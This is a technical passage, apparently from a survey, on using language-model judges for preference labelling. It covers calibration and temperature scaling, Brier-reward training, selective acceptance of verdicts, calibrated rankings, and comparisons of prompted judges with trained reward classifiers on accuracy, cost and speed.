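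With the same accuracy but a probability of 1 for every verdict, Qwen2.5-7B would have had an error of 0.269, so its actual probabilities were only slightly better. It gave its verdict a probability above 0.9 in about 91% of pairs, and 25% of those verdicts were wrong.

Larger judges had lower calibration errors mainly because they were right more often. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 21.7% of MT-Bench pairs, with a calibration error of 0.198, and on 11.9% of RewardBench pairs, with a calibration error of 0.107. In both cases the calibration error is close to the error rate, as it would be for a judge that nearly always gives its choice a probability close to 1.

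Averaging the probabilities from both presentation orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's error on MT-Bench to 0.143 without using any labels, because the averaged probability is no longer close to 0 or 1 when the judge's preference changes with the order. Averaging does not correct overconfidence on pairs where the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

### The chance of being right and the share of people

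A judge's probability can estimate either the chance that its verdict matches the majority's choice or p*(x), the share of people who prefer B. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge with this information should report 1.0 for the chance that the verdict "B" matches the majority's choice and 0.7 for the share.

Whether a judge looks calibrated depends on whether the gold set contains single votes or majority labels. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair and the judge always picks the majority's choice. If it reports 0.7 each time, it is perfectly calibrated against single votes but looks underconfident by 0.3 against majority labels. If it reports 1.0, it is perfectly calibrated against majority labels but overconfident by 0.3 against single votes. Someone deciding whether to accept a hard label needs the chance that the verdict matches the majority label, while soft labels for training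 should estimate the share of people who prefer each response.

Even a well-calibrated probability of 0.5 can mean two things. People may be evenly divided, as they might be over two condolence messages, or the judge may be unable to tell which of two proofs contains an error. A stronger judge would help only in the second case. To distinguish the two, a judge would have to report a range for the share of people who prefer one response, as well as a single estimate.

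### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

Landesberg compared the judge's token probabilities with its stated probabilities on 490 pairs. The table groups the pairs by the judge's probability that response A was better. For each group, it shows the average probability and how often A was better according to the reference scores supplied with the data.

| Probability given to A | Stated, average | A better | Token, average | A better |
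|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The errors given earlier, 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, are averages that weight the five groups equally. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the token errors in those two groups were 0.29 and 0.37. Weighting the groups by size would therefore make the average token error even larger.

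The difference is much smaller for other judges. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured calibration errors of 0.118 for stated probabilities and 0.129 for token probabilities with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and 0.185 and 0.210 with Qwen2.5-7B. Each pair also had ten votes, and token probabilities were slightly closer than stated ones to the vote shares. Stated probabilities improved on both measures when the judge reasoned first.

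Several differences between the set-ups could explain the gap. Li and colleagues tested different judges, used ten weighted groups instead of five unweighted ones, and treated the majority of ten votes as the correct answer. Majority labels make an overconfident judge look better calibrated, because a probability of 0.99 is nearly right whenever the judge picks the majority's choice, even if three voters in ten disagree.

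The wording of the request may matter too. Landesberg asked for the probability that one response is better, as did Li and colleagues. Badshah and colleagues asked for a score from 0 (a total guess) to 1 (absolute certainty). A judge that follows this instruction will score a guess at 0, even though a guess between two responses is right half the time, so its scores will not be calibrated probabilities. The stated scores still had a lower error than token probabilities in most of their tests, but for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench the error was 0.213 for stated scores and 0.107 for token probabilities.

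Their results also show that a probability can have a low calibration error without being useful. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 expected by chance. Across four judges and three datasets, stated scores had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50, so they contained almost no information about which verdicts were wrong. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.80.

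Having a gold set favours token probabilities, because a developer can use it to rescale numbers that are overconfident but rank the verdicts usefully. Rescaling cannot make well-calibrated numbers informative if they do not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Without a gold set, a probability the judge states in its answer is often the safer soft label.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to rescale is temperature scaling. It converts a probability to log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts back:

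adjusted probability = sigmoid(log(p / (1 − p)) / T)

A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.47, which the sigmoid converts back to a probability of 0.81. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.60 into 0.55. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. No probability crosses 0.5, so the winner stays the same.

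This is the same calculation that a sampling temperature performs on two tokens, except that the developer chooses T to fit labelled data. The developer usually picks the T that minimises the average log loss over a gold set, where the loss for each pair is −log of the probability given to the response that won. The developer then uses that T for all new pairs. The gold labels have to be single votes if the target is the share of people who prefer a response, and majority or expert labels if the target is the chance that the verdict is right.

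A few hundred gold-labelled pairs can be enough to fit T, because it is the only parameter. If the judge gave 0.95 on 200 gold pairs and was right on 81% of them, fitting T would adjust 0.95 to 0.81, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5 points. Measuring how well the adjustment works requires additional gold pairs that weren't used to fit T.

Li and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered Gemma-2-9B's calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.210 to 0.153. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, applied the method to scores. Their judges graded each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and they took the average difference between the two responses, s. They then fitted

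P(A preferred) = sigmoid(β × s)

to human votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. Here β plays the role of 1/T. For Qwen3-32B, β was 0.50, and fitting it reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. The 0.14 comes from setting β to 1, which is an arbitrary starting point because a difference between scores is not a probability to begin with. About 40% of the human votes were ties, so the fitted value is the probability that people prefer A given that they have a preference.

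A single temperature cannot correct miscalibration that differs between categories. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to its verdicts on equal numbers of mathematics and creative-writing pairs, but is right on 95% of the mathematics pairs and 65% of the creative-writing pairs. Temperature scaling will lower both probabilities to about 0.80, which is too low for mathematics and too high for creative writing. The developer can fit a separate temperature for each category, but this requires labelled pairs from every category.

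Scaling with a single temperature also does not remove a judge's bias towards one position. Li and colleagues tested two methods meant to remove this bias without labels. One measures the judge's preference when the input is an empty placeholder such as "N/A" and corrects for it. This helped Qwen2.5-7B but increased Gemma-2-9B's calibration error from 0.129 to 0.160. The other corrects for the judge's average preference over a batch, which changed little for either model. Neither method addresses overconfidence, which was the larger problem.

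A fitted temperature, β, may not suit new data. For five of the judges that Kargi and Salinas used, the β from one set of Chatbot Arena votes worked nearly as well on newer votes and on ComparIA, a French-language collection, but this was not true of the two Qwen judges. For Qwen3.5-27B, the best β was 0.60 on the original votes and 0.14 on the French ones, so a score difference of 3 points meant a probability of 0.86 in the first collection and 0.60 in the second.

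### Training a judge to report the share

Li and colleagues also trained judges to write a probability that matches the share of voters who prefer B. One of their methods is reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. The judge writes a probability p, and one voter's choice y is 1 for B and 0 for A. The reward is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

An answer that contains no readable probability gets a reward of 0.

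A judge earns the highest average reward by reporting the true share. If 70% of voters prefer B and the judge reports 0.7, its average reward is 0.7 × (1 − 0.09) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.49) = 0.79. Reporting 1.0 gives 0.70, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.75. In general, for a true share p*, the average reward is

1 − (p − p*)² − p*(1 − p*)

The judge cannot change the last term, and the middle term is zero only when p equals p*. If the judge's report varies between runs, the average reward also falls by the variance of the reports, so the best judge gives the same number every time. With a reward that only counts correct winners, a judge can get the highest average reward without consistently reporting p*.

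Because the argument requires only one vote per pair, Li and colleagues could compare two ways of using 50,000 labels. For reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 prompts with one label each. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and trained the judge to write the observed share of votes. They tested both methods on 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each. In the table, squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of those ten votes, and agreement is measured against the majority vote.

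| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, agreement | Qwen2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen2.5-7B, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

For Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling achieved most of the reduction in squared error and did better than supervised fine-tuning. Its calibration error was also slightly lower than reinforcement learning's (0.083 against 0.088). Reinforcement learning's main advantage for this model was picking the majority's choice more often, which temperature scaling cannot do. Qwen2.5-7B started less accurate and gained more from training on every measure.

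A squared error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Part of this error comes from noise in the test labels. When the true share is 70%, the share in ten votes varies enough that even a perfect judge would have an average squared error of 0.021.

Single labels probably work better because the model sees more prompts. Qwen2.5-7B did worse when Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each than on the 50,000 prompts with one. They also tried a reward based on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier reward does. It gave worse results for both models, perhaps because the large penalties made training less stable.

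These labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, rather than from people. The model produced each vote after receiving one of seven personas. The everyday user had four times the weight of any other persona, and the rest included a technical specialist, a safety advocate and someone who prefers short answers. A share of 0.7 therefore means that seven of ten such runs preferred B, and the choice of personas partly determines how much the votes disagree. The experiment shows that a judge can learn a distribution of votes from single labels, but not that the learned probabilities match any human population.

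The tests against human judgments are more limited. On PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human labels each, the Gemma-2-9B judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority on 73.2%, compared with an earlier figure of 66.5% for GPT-4. Agreement doesn't show whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated. Li and colleagues also predicted the win rate of one Gemma model against another on 900 Chatbot Arena prompts. Their trained judges came closer to the human result than untrained ones, but the best estimate was 36.6%, compared with the human figure of 43.4%.

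### Accepting only some verdicts

Someone who needs reliable hard labels can accept the judge's most certain verdicts and send the rest to people, which doesn't require a correct probability for every pair. *SCOPE* chooses the certainty cut-off in three steps.

1. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the developer averages the two probabilities.
2. The developer computes the entropy of the average p, which is −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]. It is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.20 when p is 0.95.
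3. On a gold set, the developer finds the highest entropy cut-off for which the number of wrong verdicts plus one is at most the target error rate times the number of accepted verdicts.

With a target of 10% and 400 accepted gold pairs, step 3 allows at most 39 wrong verdicts. This is one fewer than the full 10%, which leaves a safety margin for the new pair. With two responses, entropy depends only on how far p is from 0.5, so a cut-off on the average probability would accept the same verdicts.

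Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 gold pairs to set the cut-off and 1,000 others to test it. They repeated the random split 1,000 times. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset. The next table shows the share of verdicts accepted.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
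| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

A stricter target can make the method almost useless. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, the method accepted 1.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 7.2% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Disagreement between people also limits how many of any judge's verdicts the method could accept at that target.

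*SCOPE* proves that the error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over many gold sets and new pairs, is at most the target. This bound isn't guaranteed for any particular pair, category or gold set, so a 10% average could consist of 2% errors in one subject and 30% in another. The theorem also requires the gold pairs and the new pairs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A gold set sampled at random from the pairs to be labelled meets this condition, but one from last year's models usually does not.

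Even with exchangeable data, the theorem is too strong. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs at every level of certainty, and the target is 10%. No cut-off can meet that target. But there is a 28% chance that the judge is right on all ten of its most certain gold pairs. The rule then sets a cut-off and accepts new verdicts, 12% of which are wrong. The proof assumes that a cut-off does as well, on average, on new pairs as on the gold pairs used to choose it.

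The problem seems to be small when the gold set is large and the judge's certainty predicts its accuracy, as in the experiments. A developer can avoid relying on the theorem by choosing the cut-off on one half of the gold set and measuring the error rate on the other half.

Accepted pairs are easier than average, so a win rate or training set based only on them will not represent the full data. Human labels also do not necessarily help most on the pairs with the least certain verdicts, because picking the wrong response does little harm when the two are nearly equal in quality. The judge that Landesberg tested was slightly more likely to be right when its top scores were further apart, but that gap was a poor guide to where a correct label would help.

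### Rankings with calibrated intervals

Calibrated pair probabilities can also improve a ranking of models. The usual method fits a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's hard verdicts and reports Elo ratings. If people prefer one model's responses 60% of the time, that model should be 70 Elo points ahead. A judge that consistently picks the response with broader appeal might choose that model's responses 75% of the time, which keeps the models in the right order but inflates the lead to 191 points.

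Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on 55 models from Chatbot Arena. For all eight, ratings based on hard verdicts were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Replacing each verdict with the fitted probability, sigmoid(β × s), reduced the average error in a model's rating from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points and barely changed the order of the models. When fitting β and estimating a model's rating, they left out all human votes on that model.

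They then used conformal prediction, which builds an interval for a new case from the errors on earlier cases. For each model with a known human rating, they divided the error in the judge's rating by its standard error. With 27 such models and a 90% target, they took the second-largest ratio. If that ratio is 2.5 and a new model's rating has a standard error of 15 points, the interval is plus or minus 37.5 points. This method requires human votes for the 27 models but not for the new one.

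Across the eight judges, the median interval width ranged from 132 to 261 points with hard verdicts and from 74 to 143 points with calibrated probabilities. The narrower intervals still contained the human rating in 92% to 96% of cases.

This guarantee also depends on exchangeability between the earlier models and the new one. Kargi and Salinas tested what happens without exchangeability by reusing the ratio from the original votes on other data. The intervals then contained the human rating only 71% of the time on the newer Chatbot Arena votes and 82% on the French ones. Recomputing the ratio from models in the new data raised both figures to about 94%, even with the old β. A map from scores to probabilities can therefore remain usable on new data even if the interval around the final rating needs recalibrating.

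### Probabilities from a classifier

A preference classifier has an advantage in calibration because it is trained with log loss, which, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. A prompted judge has had no comparable training on preference labels, so its token probabilities match the share of voters who prefer a response only by chance.

The difference between two scores from a scalar reward model, unlike a single score, is a probability in log-odds form, but only if the developer trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss or fitted a scale afterwards.

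Training a classifier with log loss does not guarantee good calibration, even on data similar to its training set. A large model can fit its training labels almost perfectly. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1 lowers the training loss further, so continued training pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. As with a judge, temperature scaling on held-out votes corrects this, using the classifier's r(A) − r(B) as the log-odds.

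Training a classifier with log loss does not ensure that its probabilities are calibrated on out-of-distribution pairs. If a large score difference reliably meant a clear preference in the training pairs but not in responses from a new policy, the classifier's probabilities would stay near 0 or 1 while its accuracy fell. Qwen3.5-27B's score differences similarly lost most of their predictive value on French prompts. None of the experiments above included a scalar reward model, so they do not show whether classifiers or judges stay better calibrated when the data changes. A developer using either one needs fresh votes on the new pairs to check its calibration.

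## Comparing a prompted judge with a trained classifier

A developer with a few thousand human labels can train a classifier on them, or keep them to check the accuracy of a language-model judge that labels everything else. The more accurate option depends largely on how closely the new pairs resemble the ones people labelled and how much more capable the judge is than the classifier's base model. Many published comparisons vary both factors at once.

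### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison runs both methods on the same pairs and scores them against the same human labels. Scores from separate samples can differ by several points just because one sample has more close pairs or excludes pairs the labellers were unsure about.

The test should include both pairs that are in-distribution for the classifier, where it has its main advantage, and pairs that are out-of-distribution, where it has its main weakness. In-distribution pairs come from the same source as the classifier's training set, with similar prompts, similar models writing the responses, and the same labellers following the same instructions. The classifier has an advantage on these pairs because it was trained on thousands of verdicts from those same labellers, while the judge has only its prompt.

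The choice of models depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether prompting or training makes a model a better labeller should use the same model for both. A developer choosing a labeller should compare the best judge they can afford with the best classifier they can train, even if the judge is far larger. If the larger judge does better, the reason may be its size rather than the prompting.

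When the two methods score closely, the result can depend on smaller choices, such as how many times the judge votes, whether it sees each pair in both orders, and whether both methods receive the same information about each response. With public benchmarks, a model may also have seen the test pairs during training, which outsiders usually cannot check.

### One model in both roles

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues compared a prompted judge, a scalar reward model, the joint pairwise classifier PairRM, and judges fine-tuned with and without reasoning, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, which contains multi-step solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training source and on RewardBench.

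The fine-tuned judge without reasoning learns to output the right verdict token, "A" or "B", straight after reading the pair. It is close to a joint pairwise classifier, except that it keeps the language model's original output layer.

Training a judge to reason is harder because the labels show only which response won, with no reasoning to imitate. The most successful method had four steps.

1. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict for pairs from one third of the training data, at temperature 1.
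2. The labels separate the texts that end in a right verdict from those that end in a wrong one.
3. Training makes the right texts more likely relative to the wrong ones for the same pairs.
4. The updated judge repeats the process on the next third.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation, applied to the judge's texts instead of a policy's responses.

The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from each training source, and on the reasoning part of RewardBench after training on UltraInteract. The prompted judge was not trained for any of these tests.

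| Use of Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, with reasoning | 67.75% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Scalar reward model | 73–74% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Fine-tuned judge, with reasoning | 73.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

On familiar data, the trained classifier, a scalar reward model, beat the prompted judge by about 6 points on UltraFeedback and 25 on UltraInteract. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the judge did better, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The classifier had probably learned some pattern that goes with winning responses in UltraInteract and losing ones in RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues do not identify the pattern.

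Answering in text did not by itself prevent this kind of failure. The judge fine-tuned on UltraInteract without reasoning scored 70.8% on the same questions, better than either classifier but worse than the prompted judge, which was not fine-tuned. The judge trained to reason beat the prompted judge by more than 10 points on these questions but scored slightly lower on the rest of RewardBench, at 75.0% against 78.0%.

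UltraFeedback, which is much broader, transferred better. After training on it, the judge without reasoning scored 78.9% overall on RewardBench and the judge with reasoning scored 81.9%. The difference may come from extra computation. The judges' scores are based on the majority of 32 votes, and voting added 3.8 points to the reasoning judge's RewardBench score, so with one vote the two would have scored about the same. How much training helped is also uncertain, because Mahan and colleagues give both 75.2% and 77.8% for the prompted judge.

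The contrast between right and wrong texts seems to have mattered. A judge trained only to imitate its own right texts reached 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the prompted judge. The researchers also told a model which response had won, asked it to explain why, and trained the judge on the explanations. That judge matched the best recipe on held-out pairs from both training sources but did worse than the prompted judge on RewardBench. They suggest this is because the explanations differ from what the judge would write itself, so on new tasks it produces reasoning unlike any it learned from. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning also did badly, scoring 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench.

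These results are strong evidence that a classifier trained on a narrow set of pairs can fail badly on other pairs, but weaker evidence about human preferences. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, so the 6-point gap measures how much training helps to predict that model's labels.

### Classifiers trained on human and judge labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the smallest PaLM 2 model, some on human labels and some on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model acting as a judge. They tested both kinds on the same held-out human preferences. The last column of the table gives the judge's own agreement with people, which they measured on different pairs.

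| Task | Classifier, human labels | Classifier, judge labels | Judge itself, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The classifier trained on human labels was more accurate on every task, by 2 to 8 points. Lee and colleagues consider this natural because the human training labels and the test labels come from the same source.

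Comparing the first and last columns is risky because the judge's figures come from samples of the training data, and the summary sample contains only pairs with confident human labels. The 1.3-point gap on summaries may therefore understate the classifier's advantage. For helpfulness, there was no such filter and both samples come from the same dataset, so most of the 7-point gap is probably real. That gap is large given that the classifier used the smallest model in the family and the judge used the largest.

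When both used the smallest model, the classifier's advantage on summaries was far larger, with 79.3% accuracy against 62.7% agreement for the prompted judge. Different samples are unlikely to explain so large a gap, especially as the filter should have raised the judge's agreement.

Better judge labels did not always produce a more accurate classifier. On summaries, the judge's agreement was highest when it used the detailed prompt with reasoning, but a classifier trained on those labels reached only 74.2% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for one trained on labels from the plain prompt. Lee and colleagues warn against using classifier accuracy to measure usefulness, because the labels from the detailed prompt produced the better policy.

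### Web applications in 2026

Judges have improved a great deal since then. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a recent one can match a classifier trained for the task. They used 6,858 pairs of web applications, ranging from games to company websites, from Code Arena, a site where people describe an application, try two versions built by different AI models, and vote for one. The researchers removed ties and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the two versions.

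The classifier was a scalar reward model built on Qwen3.5-9B and trained on 20,160 earlier votes from the same site. All the test votes came from July 2026, after the training period, so the classifier was tested on newer and more advanced applications than those in its training data. The judges were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna, and each compared every pair in both orders.

The experiment also varied the models' input. In the simplest version, they received only the applications' code. In another, they also received a screenshot of each application's opening page. In the fullest version, an AI agent operated each application for up to 30 steps by clicking and typing, and the models also received a recording of this.

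Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters on 65.6% of pairs when given only the code. Adding the screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding the recording raised it to 69.1%. Chi and colleagues give two figures for the classifier's accuracy with code alone, 68.2% and 69.7%, perhaps because they tested it with different amounts of code. They also give two figures for its accuracy with recordings, 70.2% and 70.8%.

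The classifier led by 3 to 4 points when the judge saw code alone, but by only 1 to 2 points when the judge also saw recordings of the application in use. The recordings improved the judge's agreement by more than the classifier's remaining lead. However, GPT 5.6 Luna did about as well without them.

Chi and colleagues chose both judges partly for their low cost, so a stronger judge might have outperformed the classifier. It is also unclear how much accuracy could still improve, because each pair has a single vote and nobody measured how often two users would agree. In separate experiments on games, with 8,640 training pairs and only code as input, increasing the classifier's size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 68.8% to 69.8%.

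A classifier's accuracy can also depend on how a developer prepares its input. When Chi and colleagues trained classifiers on one AI agent's recordings of games and tested them on a weaker agent's recordings of the same games, accuracy fell by about 3 points. The weaker agent's recordings may have shown less of each game, so the drop could reflect missing information rather than a failure to generalise. Classifiers trained on recordings of random clicking did slightly better when tested on a more capable agent's recordings, which supports this explanation.

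### Benchmarks with many models

General benchmarks cover more judges and classifiers, though most test whether a model picks the correct response, not the one people would prefer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For each judge, it reports the better result from two methods, picking the best response or rating the four separately.

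The top scorer was a classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. It averaged 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, the two prompted judges. Both judges date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may well do better. Results also varied widely by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the classifier in mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but lower at rejecting off-topic responses (80.5% to 98.4%).

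*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) shows a similar split. Classifiers took most of the top places overall, but most scored only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, where models that answer in text scored above 90%. This is probably because a judge can work through a solution before choosing, while a classifier has to score it in one pass.

The ranking can also change when a benchmark tests for distraction by style. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for some 2024 models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style distract a model from differences in content. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a scalar reward model, scored higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench (90.4% to 86.7%) but lower on RM-Bench (67.7% to 72.5%).

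Specialist material tests whether a general classifier works in a new field. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to legal queries in Chinese, on tasks such as recalling statutes, analysing evidence and drafting indictments. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best judge at 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. The best classifier reached 78.1%.

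Several models appear in both this test and *RewardBench 2*.

| Model | Type | *RewardBench 2* (guessing: 25%) | *LegalRewardBench* (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 77.7% | 78.5% |

The Llama classifier went from leading Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 5 points to trailing it by 10. Huang and colleagues attribute the classifiers' weak results to a lack of good legal preference data. The language of the data may matter as much as its legal content, because the classifier built on Qwen3, a Chinese company's model, did much better than the Llama one. A developer who picks a classifier by its score on a general benchmark could therefore easily pick the wrong one for their own material.

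In the same results, classifiers did better than prompted judges when both used the same base model, even though the classifiers had no special training in the field. Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% as a classifier and 75.7% as a judge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.9% and 67.4%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.4% and 56.2%. The top judges beat the classifiers because they are far more capable models, and nobody has reported training a classifier from one of them on this task.

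The way Huang and colleagues chose their pairs probably helped the judges somewhat. Fixed rules or a commercial language model scored the responses, a human annotator checked each pair, and the benchmark kept only the pairs where the annotator agreed with the scores. This removed pairs on which a language model and a legal annotator disagree, which are the ones a judge would be most likely to get wrong.

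### Cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling one pair of summaries with GPT-4. They assumed 830 input tokens and a 61-token explanation, in both presentation orders, at $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06

The cost of a human label is based on Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67 per label. The cost comparison leaves out training annotators and setting up the judge. It also counts only one judge call for each order of the summaries, although the method makes a second call to read the probabilities. Counting that call at full price would raise the judge's cost to about $0.11 per label, a sixth of the human cost instead of less than a tenth.

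Token prices change often and vary widely between models, so a new estimate has to choose one. The calculation below assumes $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, round figures that do not belong to any particular model. Everything else about the judge stays the same, with one call in each order and no discounts. A pair then costs

2 × (830 × $2 + 61 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0045

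If the judge writes 1,000 reasoning tokens in each call and the provider charges for them as output, the cost rises to $0.025, about four fifths of which is for reasoning. The reasoning may not be worth the money, because it raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on *LegalRewardBench* only from 86.2% to 86.9%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better without it.

A classifier has a large initial cost and a small running cost, so it becomes cheaper than the judge after enough pairs:

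break-even pairs = (human labels + training) / (judge's cost per pair − classifier's cost per pair)

Collecting one human label for each of 10,000 pairs costs $6,700, at $0.67 per label. The table also uses assumed costs of $100 to train an 8-billion-parameter classifier and $0.0001 per pair to run it. It excludes staff time and the gold set, which both methods need.

| Judge | Cost per pair | Break-even pairs |
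|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices | $0.057 | 119,000 |
| Assumed price, short explanation | $0.0045 | 1.5 million |
| Assumed price, 1,000 extra reasoning tokens per call | $0.025 | 278,000 |

Doubling the token prices roughly halves the number of pairs the classifier must label to repay its cost, while more expensive human labels raise that number. If each human label required a lawyer at an assumed $10, the classifier would need to label about 4.1 million pairs to break even with the reasoning judge.

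Evaluating a few models takes thousands of comparisons, well below any of these numbers, but reinforcement learning can reach them. Chi and colleagues trained a policy for 35 updates with 3,072 responses each, or 107,520 responses in one short run. If a judge compared each response with a reference answer, and the texts were as short as the Reddit summaries, the judging would cost about $490 without the extra reasoning and $2,600 with it. After three such runs, the reasoning judge would have cost at least as much as the human labels needed to train a classifier.

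Training a classifier on the judge's labels lowers the initial cost. Labelling 10,000 pairs with the reasoning judge costs about $245, and the classifier becomes cheaper than further use of the judge after only about 14,000 pairs. But classifiers trained on judge labels were 2 to 8 points less accurate in Lee and colleagues' tests. The break-even calculation assumes that both methods are equally accurate, so a developer first has to check this on a gold set.

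### Speed

A language model reads its whole input in parallel but writes one token at a time. A scalar reward model writes no tokens and a judge that answers directly writes only one, so their speeds differ mostly because of model size. Reasoning makes a judge much slower, since 1,000 reasoning tokens take ten seconds at an assumed 100 tokens per second.

The judge's delay hardly matters for labelling a fixed dataset, because a developer can run many calls at once. In reinforcement learning, however, it can leave expensive hardware idle until the rewards arrive. The number of calls also grows quickly with the number of responses per prompt if the judge compares every pair.

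### Changing the criteria and reading the explanations

Rewriting a judge's prompt is much quicker than collecting new labels for a classifier, and a developer can test the new prompt on a gold set the same day. The prompt can also include information about each case. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to each legal query, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. An ordinary scalar reward model is not trained to use a reference answer, so adding one to its input may not help.

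A prompt can only convey criteria that someone can put into words, whereas a classifier can learn preferences that labellers show in their choices but could not describe. This may be part of the reason classifiers do so well on data similar to what they were trained on.

Judges can also explain their verdicts, which helps a developer find a badly worded prompt or a wrong label. But an explanation can be false even when the verdict is reasonable. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge rejected a summary partly for stating that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary actually mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Jeong and colleagues found that a judge can also give an accurate explanation and then pick the wrong response. An explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

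### Reproducibility and access to gradients

A company that hosts a model can update or withdraw it, and the same prompt may then produce different labels. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not be exactly reproducible because the PaLM 2 models on Google Cloud are subject to change. Win rates from before and after such a change are not comparable unless the developer reruns the judge on the old pairs. Developers can detect changes more easily if they keep the raw outputs, record the exact model version and regularly repeat the gold-set test, but they cannot rerun a withdrawn model.

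A developer can store the weights of a trained classifier or an open-weight judge and run the same model years later. A developer who relies on a model hosted by a company may not be able to do this. Many classifiers and judges are available in both forms.

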